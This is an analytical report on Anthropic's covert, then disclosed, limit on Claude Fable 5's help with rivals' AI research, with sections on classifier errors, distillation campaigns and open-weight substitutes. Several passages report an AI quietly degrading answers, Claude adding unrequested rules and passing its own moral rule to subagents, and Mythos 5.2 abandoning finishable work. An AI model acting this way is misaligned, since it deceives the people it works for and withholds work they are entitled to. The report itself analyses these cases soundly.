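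These considerations only partly support the limit. Anthropic's own research also uses up the time for study and rule-making, and the limit did not slow that research. Preserving democracies' lead is a reason to slow Chinese labs, but Fable 5's limit applied equally to followers in Paris and San Francisco. It also applied regardless of a lab's safeguards, although Anthropic's stated reason for worrying was weak safeguards.

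### Two days of criticism

AI researchers found the passage, on page 13 of a 319-page document, within hours. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

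Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed the weakened answers and that Anthropic had not disclosed the limit. But the system card did disclose it, and the published objections were mainly to what people had read there. Nobody seems to have identified an answer that the limit made worse, which would have been hard to do.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In the revised card, dated 11 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden methods with a classifier like those for the other subjects. Lambert had asked in his first article why Anthropic did not have such a classifier.

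When the classifier catches a request, the outcome currently depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers instead, and the user learns which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a code for the reason, unless the customer has set up another model to take over. Without that setup, agents that a follower runs overnight through the API could stop at the first blocked request.

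There was a reasonable case for the hidden design, which can use a narrower filter because it gives evaders no feedback. An open refusal shows people trying to get around the filter which requests it catches, so they can reword a request until it passes. To compensate, Anthropic has to make the filter broader, which affects more innocent customers, as the company warned when it made the change.

Hiding the limit harms a much larger group. Anyone who gets a poor answer to a machine learning question has reason to wonder whether Anthropic weakened it, but cannot check. A follower that receives a refusal can switch to another lab's agent at once, but one that receives a subtly worse training program may discover the problem only after days of computing on thousands of chips. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could do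 harm. With the hidden limit, Anthropic came close to doing this deliberately.

Lambert also objected to calling this a safety measure. Anthropic openly switched models for requests about hacking and biological weapons but hid how it handled requests about AI research, the one area where its customers were also its competitors. To him this looked more like protecting a lead. He credited Anthropic for changing course quickly but thought the change did not fully restore trust.

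A leader could limit its rivals for safety or commercial reasons, so the limit alone is poor evidence of motive. Anthropic probably had both motives. If it cared only about safety, it would have had reason to exempt labs with good safeguards, and a company concerned only with its lead would have had little reason to describe a hidden limit in a public document. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering just over a week before the release, and a limit that affects 0.03% of traffic costs almost no revenue.

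### Telling frontier work from ordinary machine learning

A classifier works from the text of a request, but frontier work differs from ordinary machine learning largely in scale and purpose, which the text may not show. The same program can train a small model on eight chips or a very large one on thousands, perhaps with only a few numbers changed in a settings file. An engineer can also ask for code that moves data between machines without mentioning a language model.

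Anthropic limited the difficulty by naming a few kinds of engineering, and it says the classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Pretraining code for thousands of chips is fairly distinctive, but much of a lab's research falls outside the named examples. Choosing ideas, preparing data, testing models and analysing results all help to build a frontier model. Universities and ordinary companies do these things too, so a filter that covers more of this work also stops more harmless work.

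Mistakes are even more common because frontier work is rare. If one request in 10,000 concerns frontier development, a million requests include 100 such requests. A classifier that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would also stop about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it stops would be harmless. To stop only 300 requests in a million, which is Anthropic's 0.03%, while still catching those 90, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless request in 4,800.

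These rates are invented, but Fable 5's other filters made many errors at first. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered one of them. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards a little too "trigger-happy" for launch. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

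Anthropic can also review an account's requests together, and a month of them would reveal a training project much more clearly than any single question. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, the company began keeping Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The rule applied to business customers who had used earlier Claude models without having their data kept. In response, Microsoft restricted its staff's use of Fable 5.

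A follower lab has stronger reasons than Microsoft to hesitate, because Anthropic, a competitor, would hold a month of the lab's training code. Anthropic has promised not to train on the data. Still, the retention rule might keep more rivals away from Anthropic's best model than the classifier does.

### What the fallback costs a rival

How much the limit slows a follower depends on how much of its work is affected and what it uses instead for that work. In the earlier example, a lab with the leader's newest tool had an uplift of 3 and made 36 months of progress in a year. The older version gave an uplift of 2.5, the lab's own tool gave 1.5, and working without AI gives 1. Amdahl's law uses these uplifts to calculate the progress that a limited customer would make. The table measures the share of work by how long it would take without AI.

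| Share of research work affected | An older model takes over | The lab's own tool takes over | No AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.3 months | 32.7 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 32.7 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| All | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |

If an older model takes over a tenth of the work, the lab loses less than a month of progress in the year, which it might not notice. It would lose six months if people had to do that tenth by hand again. Most followers' losses would be much closer to the smaller figure, because Anthropic offers Opus as the substitute and other labs also sell agents.

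Fable 5's advantage over its substitute, Opus 4.8, was also moderate. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other leading models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts its lead over Opus 4.8 at only four points on an independent index that combines many tests. Opus 4.8 also cost half as much, so a follower that fell back to it lost some speed but saved some money.

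This kind of disclosed limit, like a refusal to sell, therefore does little to slow a rival that has a good alternative. The hidden limit might have slowed rivals more, because they would not have known when to switch, but any estimate of its effect would be a guess.

### Rich rivals and open researchers

Will Brown, of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect, complained that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limit would extend to people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried academics would no longer be able to test the model properly.

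The revised design addresses some of these problems. A researcher who wants to measure Fable 5 can see when Opus has answered instead and exclude those results. A team that trains a small model on medical images doesn't need a pretraining pipeline for a frontier language model, so its requests should rarely trigger the filter except by mistake.

Groups that build open models are in a worse position. Their work includes the pretraining and distributed training that Anthropic named, on a smaller scale than at a large company but with much the same code. A rich rival would probably trigger the filter more often, since it does more of this work, but each refusal sets it back less. It has engineers who have written such code before, contracts with several suppliers and perhaps its own agent, as OpenAI has with Codex. A group of ten people with one subscription has fewer ways to replace the lost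 help, though it can use Opus on the same terms as everyone else.

Lambert thinks the open groups matter more than their size suggests, because they let people outside a few companies understand how the models work. If he is right, a limit that barely slows the large labs but discourages open ones would make AI less safe, because fewer people could examine it. The opposing worry is that anyone can download an open model, including people who would remove its safeguards, so Anthropic's concern about matching safeguards applies to open developers at least as much as to closed ones.

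Anthropic could exempt groups that it has checked. It already does so in cybersecurity and biomedical research, through verification programmes that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes. An equivalent for AI development would require Anthropic to decide which of its competitors are safe enough to have its best tool. Such exemptions would match its stated reason for the limit more closely than limiting everyone, but they would give Brown more grounds for complaint. An outside body could make the decision instead, if labs accepted one.

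*Behold Mythos!* rejects even the open limit. It compares Anthropic to a Microsoft that banned developers from using Windows to build rival applications, or a Google that banned searches about how to start a competitor. The comparison works best for small firms that can't easily go elsewhere. But Windows doesn't write the rival application, so a closer comparison is a consulting firm that declines to advise its own competitors. Few people would call that unfair unless it were the only good firm.

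### From a filter to the model's training

The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, mentions extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) likewise names the substitute models for Fable 5.2 only in those two fields. It is therefore unclear how far the June filter still operates. On 28 November, however, Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus said of the old limits that blocked requests now produce a visible message and in some cases pass to another model, which suggests that the filter is still in use.

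Anthropic also changed the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to limit certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. Anthropic says the changes should not interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine learning research. Opus 5.5, released in September, does not have these changes, so a follower that distrusts Fable 5.2 for AI research can use Opus 5.5 instead.

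A limit built in during training avoids some of the classifier's problems. Users can't get around it by rewording a request, because the model lacks the ability and doesn't depend on a filter to recognise the subject. But the limit applies to every customer, whatever they are building, and users get no notice when it makes an answer worse, so they can't tell whether a poor answer came from the limit or from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic has at least announced this limit, unlike the June one, which would have been secret to anyone who had not read the card.

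The training limit also affects the gap between internal and commercial tools. METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the *Fable and Mythos 5.2* post on his newsletter thezvi, judges the two to be reasonably close, so the loss to customers may be small. He thinks Anthropic may also have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety policy, which imposes further obligations once AI doubles the pace of its progress.

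The numbers were close enough to make this plausible. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times (range 1.62 to 2.28), and METR had just estimated the speed-up of research inside Anthropic with a newer internal model at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. But the day after the release, Anthropic stated in its filing for the share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so weakening the product to avoid the threshold would have gained it only a day. The stated aim of not speeding up other developers explains the change at least as well.

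It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google limits its models in a similar way. Both forbid customers by contract to build competing models, but that is different from making a model give less help. In June, The Batch called the limits on Fable 5 unprecedented. Understanding AI wrote that the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Neither publication could rule out hidden limits in other companies' models, since outsiders learned of Anthropic's only because the company published it.

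### The complaints of November 2026

Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* ("What Anthropic admits about Claude") reports that in late November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who had a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude tries to spoil AI research at every stage and, when challenged, admits to a mistake without explaining it. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from Claude.

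Some other complaints had little to do with frontier models. Jake Kozloski, who runs an AI matchmaking company, objected that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin colour and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. In his logs, Claude appeared to pass a moral rule of its own to the other agents it was directing. This is a real problem for a customer, but it looks more like excessive moral caution than an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

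Arbus denied that Anthropic trains Claude to sabotage work. His explanation was that, on long jobs, Claude sometimes sticks too rigidly to rules it has set for itself and declines things it could do. He said Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in Opus 5.5. He conceded that the company had lowered the quality of some answers about AI research during Fable 5's first two days. He called this a mistake and said the company no longer did it when running its models.

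Anthropic's tests show a loss of reliability that would matter to a follower whatever its cause. On open research problems, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, 6–13% of its medium and hard sessions ended with work undone that it could have finished, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Later tests showed that different instructions and changes to the harness could reduce the early stopping, so a lab with a good harness would probably lose less reliability.

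Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, pointed out that a chatbot's confession proves nothing, since chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. He still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work at the frontier, partly because it has admitted limiting Fable 5.2's research abilities. A better test would run Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 many times on the same tasks, half about training language models and half about equally difficult software of another kind. If Fable 5.2 fell behind only on the language model tasks, the training limit would be the likely cause. If both models gave up equally often on both kinds of task, Arbus's explanation would be more plausible.

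## Training on a leader's outputs

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 restrict the engineering work Claude does for rival labs. A rival can also train its own model on Claude's answers. If Anthropic then closes the rival's account, its engineers lose the speed-up they got from using Claude, but its model keeps the improvements from training.

xAI seems to have used Claude in both ways. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some of its staff wrote code with Claude instead of with xAI's own model, Grok. In June, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relayed a report by The Information that xAI had also trained its coding models directly on Claude's answers for months, and that its engineers carried on after Anthropic cut the company off in January.

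### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. At each position, training lowers

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*, and the sum covers every possible token. API customers don't get all of these probabilities. They see only the token *w* that the teacher chose, so they can only lower −log *q*(*w*). If the teacher gave one word 60% and another 40%, the student learns about one of them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning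 data that a model has written.

A follower that wanted a better coding agent would go through roughly five steps:

1. Its engineers collect programming tasks, preferably with tests that show whether a solution works.
2. The teacher solves the tasks, and the lab records each solution with the steps that led to it.
3. The lab throws out the failures.
4. The student learns to predict the remaining text, one token at a time. This is supervised fine-tuning.
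5. The student attempts more tasks itself, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

The teacher's answers are useful mainly up to the fourth step. In the fifth, the student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning. A teacher can still grade the attempts, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest models for this, because such grading is messy and the models are too expensive.

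Lambert puts a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. The set for Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build, contained 20 billion tokens. At Parekh's figure of 31 million tokens for a 36-hour research run, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would use 20 billion tokens in less than an hour, or in about eight hours at a tenth of that rate. At $25 per million tokens, Opus 4.8's price for output, 20 billion tokens cost $500,000. A lab has to buy more tokens than it keeps, but even ten times as many would cost $5 million, compared with the $75 million a year that 500 researchers would spend on agents at the median rate in OpenAI's research organisation.

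The two uses also need different tokens. Working agents mostly read a lab's logs and edit its files, and few of those tokens matter once the job is done. Training a student model takes many worked examples of the same few skills, which the lab can reuse. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that a team pays once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then trains a local system on it. The best examples also include the teacher model's reasoning, and Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without it. Leading labs hide most of that reasoning from customers, so the answers they sell are less useful for training than for getting work done.

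### Work that doubles as training data

A coding agent's log resembles the record in the second step. It contains the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the results and the final change to the code. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) accompanies a course on training a coding agent, and the first class taught fine-tuning on such logs. Because the harness usually runs on the customer's machine, a follower that has used a leader's agent for a year may have a year of logs. The follower paid to get its own work done, but could later train on the logs.

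Logs from a code editor can be more valuable than a model's outputs alone because they also record what people did. Sacra's *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset* describes Cursor's data as code changes linked to the surrounding project and the user's corrections. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI had finished training a large model tuned on Cursor's data. Many of Cursor's users had chosen Claude, so their logs would contain Claude's work, but it is unclear how much of it reached xAI's model. If a developer had corrected one of Claude's mistakes, the log would also contain a better answer than Claude's, which a model trained on the log could learn.

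Some developers abroad have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Those people may have been doing ordinary work, and only the buyers were distilling.

### What the leading labs allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation after the Chinese company released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

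That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the requests targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning.

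The counts in the table are Anthropic's. The token figures are rough because they rely on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Accused lab | Alleged exchanges | Rough number of tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
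| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

Anthropic said it had linked the February campaigns to the three labs with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that the lab moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's statement describes the records behind these claims but does not include them, so outsiders cannot check them.

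American security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. MeriTalk reported that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. This makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, although it is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, noted only one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

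### The replies, and what is on the record

The accused Chinese companies had not responded publicly by late September, according to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*. But China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's argument defends the method but doesn't settle whether the companies used fraudulent accounts.

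Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of books. Authors and news organisations are suing OpenAI over similar claims.

The strongest evidence on the Chinese side comes from researchers' accounts of their own work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the article in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how it selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on material that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote in languages other than Chinese. However, these papers don't establish that Alibaba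 ran the campaign against Claude, and the Shanghai team's dataset was tiny compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

An American lab has also admitted to training on a leader's outputs. Musk said in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called this standard in the industry. The allegation that xAI trained on Claude has weaker support, because it depends on The Information's reporting.

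### How much the student gains

American officials think Chinese companies have gained a lot from distillation. The September advisory called it the "critical core" of their model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). One official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

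Nathan Lambert's estimate falls between the two. Based on Anthropic's February figures, he thought DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model, although Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its statement. He thought the other two labs had used Claude enough to improve their models meaningfully in the later stages of training, but he did not consider distillation crucial to those labs' abilities. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly make the student model worse, so a lab has to learn how to use them.

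Lambert also distrusts the labs' account, and in June he wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic's claims were not transparent enough to be fully believable. Anthropic did not specify in its February statement whether the requests came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code, and an agent would probably learn more from logs of Claude Code at work than from chat answers. Lambert wants the labs to stop people from abusing their APIs, but he argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the phrase "distillation attacks" will give a bad name to a method that universities and ordinary companies need.

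By his later account, distillation helps most when a lab moves into a subject where it is far behind. His example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American labs have a large lead. A few good solutions from a leading model could get a student model started, but most of the work would remain. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and teams building open models have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

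Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He sees a teacher's answers mainly as a way to give a student enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to build on. He points out that DeepSeek, in its original R1 paper, trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from a teacher. The method worked, though it was less efficient and the model was slightly odd. Labs can also pay people to write worked solutions, as American labs do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. Beren thinks Chinese labs could buy such data at home, and that they distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

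The R1 experiment is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that a lab without a teacher model needs more time and computing power but can still train a reasoning model. It tested reasoning in early 2025, so it is weaker evidence about agents that work for hours. Losing the teacher would also set back a lab with few chips more. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if labs could no longer get the leaders' outputs, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

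Most participants in this debate have a stake in it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and wanted tighter export controls, Zyphra distils from other models, and Lambert builds open models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure it.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued in September that Chinese labs "can never get ahead" because they distil. Lambert had argued in February that a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from, given good data and fast releases. His example was Claude Sonnet, which was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

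### A second reason to restrict access

A leader that worries about lead amplification already has a reason not to sell its agent to rivals, because the agent speeds up their research. Distillation adds another, because rivals can train their own agents on its answers, and the leader can't undo that improvement by cutting off access. Suppose a follower rents a leader's agent with an uplift of 2.5 for six months and then loses it. With its own tool at 1.5, the follower makes 24 months of progress in the year. If training on the leader's answers has raised its own tool to 1.8 by the cutoff, it makes 25.8 months of progress that year, and 3.6 months more than it otherwise would in every later year without the leader's agent. The 1.8 is invented, and in Lambert's view the true gain may be smaller.

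A banned lab can also learn from a leader's answers indirectly, by training on the outputs of another model that was trained on them. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, notes that this was lawful, whereas similar use of GPT or Claude would break their makers' terms. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, Kimi's maker, used Claude's answers to improve its models, but did not name Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 was among those models, some of what it learned from Claude's answers may have passed to Inkling.

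Protection against distillation therefore tends to affect everyone who uses the model, as Fable 5's filter did. Lambert suspects that leading labs could stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning only by making the model less capable. Anthropic also has a safety argument for accepting such drawbacks. In its August 2026 risk report, which 龙 quotes, it warned that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Even so, Lambert doubts that any leading lab will give up its API soon.

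The leaders have little legal protection against distillation so far. American courts have not decided whether it can count as theft of trade secrets. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that export controls don't cover distillation through an API. Anthropic has asked Congress to respond with tighter chip controls, arguing that a lab needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. These controls might slow Alibaba or Moonshot but would not affect an American follower such as xAI.

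## Open-weight coding agents as a fallback

A lab that loses access to a leader's coding agent can download an open-weight substitute and run it on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. How much this helps depends on how good the open-weight models are, what they cost to run, and whether companies keep publishing better ones. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

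### From download to working agent

The lab first has to choose a model. Public rankings can shorten the list, but testing the candidates on the lab's own past work is better. The lab can take a few hundred changes that its engineers have already made and checked, give each candidate the code as it stood before the change, and count how often the agent's version passes the same tests. If the code has stayed private, no candidate can have trained on it.

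Hosting companies can run the model for a lab. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If one host drops a lab, another can serve the same weights, whereas only Anthropic and its approved resellers can serve Claude. A lab that wants no outsider to see its code can run the model itself.

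Connecting the model to a harness is easier because common hosting software follows the request format that Codex CLI and some other harnesses expect, though small mismatches can still cause problems. According to a user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires the harness to send back the model's earlier reasoning and tool requests with each new prompt. A harness that returned only the visible text would omit some of this context.

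Finally, the lab rewrites the instructions and safety checks it had adjusted to the old model, and it may fine-tune the new one on its own code. The sellers' terms forbid training on logs from the leader's agent, so the lab should use code changes its own staff wrote.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much additional post-training, the stage after pretraining, can improve an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more computing power spent on post-training. Agent Arena uses real users' sessions to estimate how much better or worse a model does than the average. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3 was 0.9% better than average on this ranking and K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better. A follower already has people who can do post-training and, unlike Moonshot, could focus it on its own kind of work. However, it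 would need a large cluster to train a model of this size.

### What one current model costs to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). The rest must also stay in the chips' memory, because the next token may need different ones. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, still far more than any single chip can hold.

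The deployment report on Hugging Face describes running Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Since an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need at least twelve chips. With sixteen, the weights filled about 103 gigabytes of each chip, leaving room for about 309,000 tokens of conversation. An agent halfway through a long job may carry 100,000 tokens, so three such agents would fill that space.

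The sixteen chips generated 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. If a lab can rent an H200 for $3 an hour, a round figure assumed for this example, the chips cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year, and a million output tokens cost about $91. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's own API price for K3.1 Pro as $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, its best model. On these numbers, running the free model costs more than twice as much per output token as using Fable 5.2.

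That is close to a worst case. Throughput was still rising at 54 requests, and the user expected newer Nvidia chips to be substantially faster. On 32 chips, the weights would also take up half as much of each chip's memory, so the lab would get roughly eight times as much memory for conversations for twice the money. But to match Moonshot's price for output, the original sixteen chips would have to generate about 1,300 tokens a second, nine times what the user measured. A lab that already runs thousands of chips can work towards that speed. For a group of ten people, a hosting company will almost certainly be cheaper.

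At Moonshot's prices, the bill for a large lab is moderate. If the 500 researchers in the earlier example had spent their $75 million a year on Fable 5.2, the same number of tokens from K3.1 Pro would cost about $19 million, since both of its token prices are a quarter of Anthropic's. This estimate leaves out the discounts that sellers give for text the model has already read, and a weaker agent may need more attempts at a job. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put the average cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, so the real saving then was about two-thirds. However, a lab that bought from Moonshot's API would again depend on a competitor that sees its code.

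### What the licence allows

Some open-weight models have licences that restrict commercial use. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, change, fine-tune and sell the model, and it doesn't ban building competitors. But a company with a "Model as a Service" business and more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Metro Libre reports similar conditions for K3.1 Pro.

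Moonshot probably aimed the first condition at hosting companies, but its literal wording covers most follower labs. The K3 licence defines Model as a Service as giving others access to "language model inference", without specifying whose model. A lab that sells an API to its own model therefore counts as a Model as a Service business, and many followers have more than $20 million in revenue.

The follower benefits from the licence's exemption for internal use, defined as any use that does not make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. Using an agent to debug the lab's cluster or write its pretraining code seems to qualify. If the agent writes part of an app that the lab sells, its output reaches third parties and the exemption may not apply. Training the lab's next commercial model on Kimi's answers is riskier still, since customers would arguably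 get some of Kimi's capabilities. In that case the lab would have to negotiate with Moonshot, whereas Anthropic and Google forbid such training in their standard terms.

Other open models have licences that allow commercial use without a revenue limit. According to GMI Cloud, a hosting company, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.1 use the MIT licence, and Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3 use Apache 2.0. A lab that wants to build an open model into its products might reasonably pick a slightly weaker one to avoid a revenue limit.

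### How far behind the models are

Raschka measures the lag by taking an open model's score and finding the date when a closed model on public sale first reached it. Other estimates use different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length. Epoch AI lists several estimates of its own in *Open-weight models*.

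| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

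The cyber figures probably overstate how far an open-weight coding agent would lag behind the leaders' tools. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and Metro Libre reports that this cut the model's score on one of the company's own security tests from 90.5% to 81%. That loss matters little to a follower that wants help with training code.

The general lag figures may be too low for a lab that has to keep using the same model, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in late July, so a lab that had adopted it then and kept it until K3.1 Pro arrived would have been about 190 days behind by the end. Switching to each new open model keeps the lag shorter, but the lab has to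 adapt its agent each time.

All these estimates count from the day a closed model went on sale or became publicly available, but the leaders' own staff get new models earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matches a score that Claude Fable 5 reached 177 days earlier. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview, from the same generation as Fable 5, in March, so Ergo may be about nine months behind what they had.

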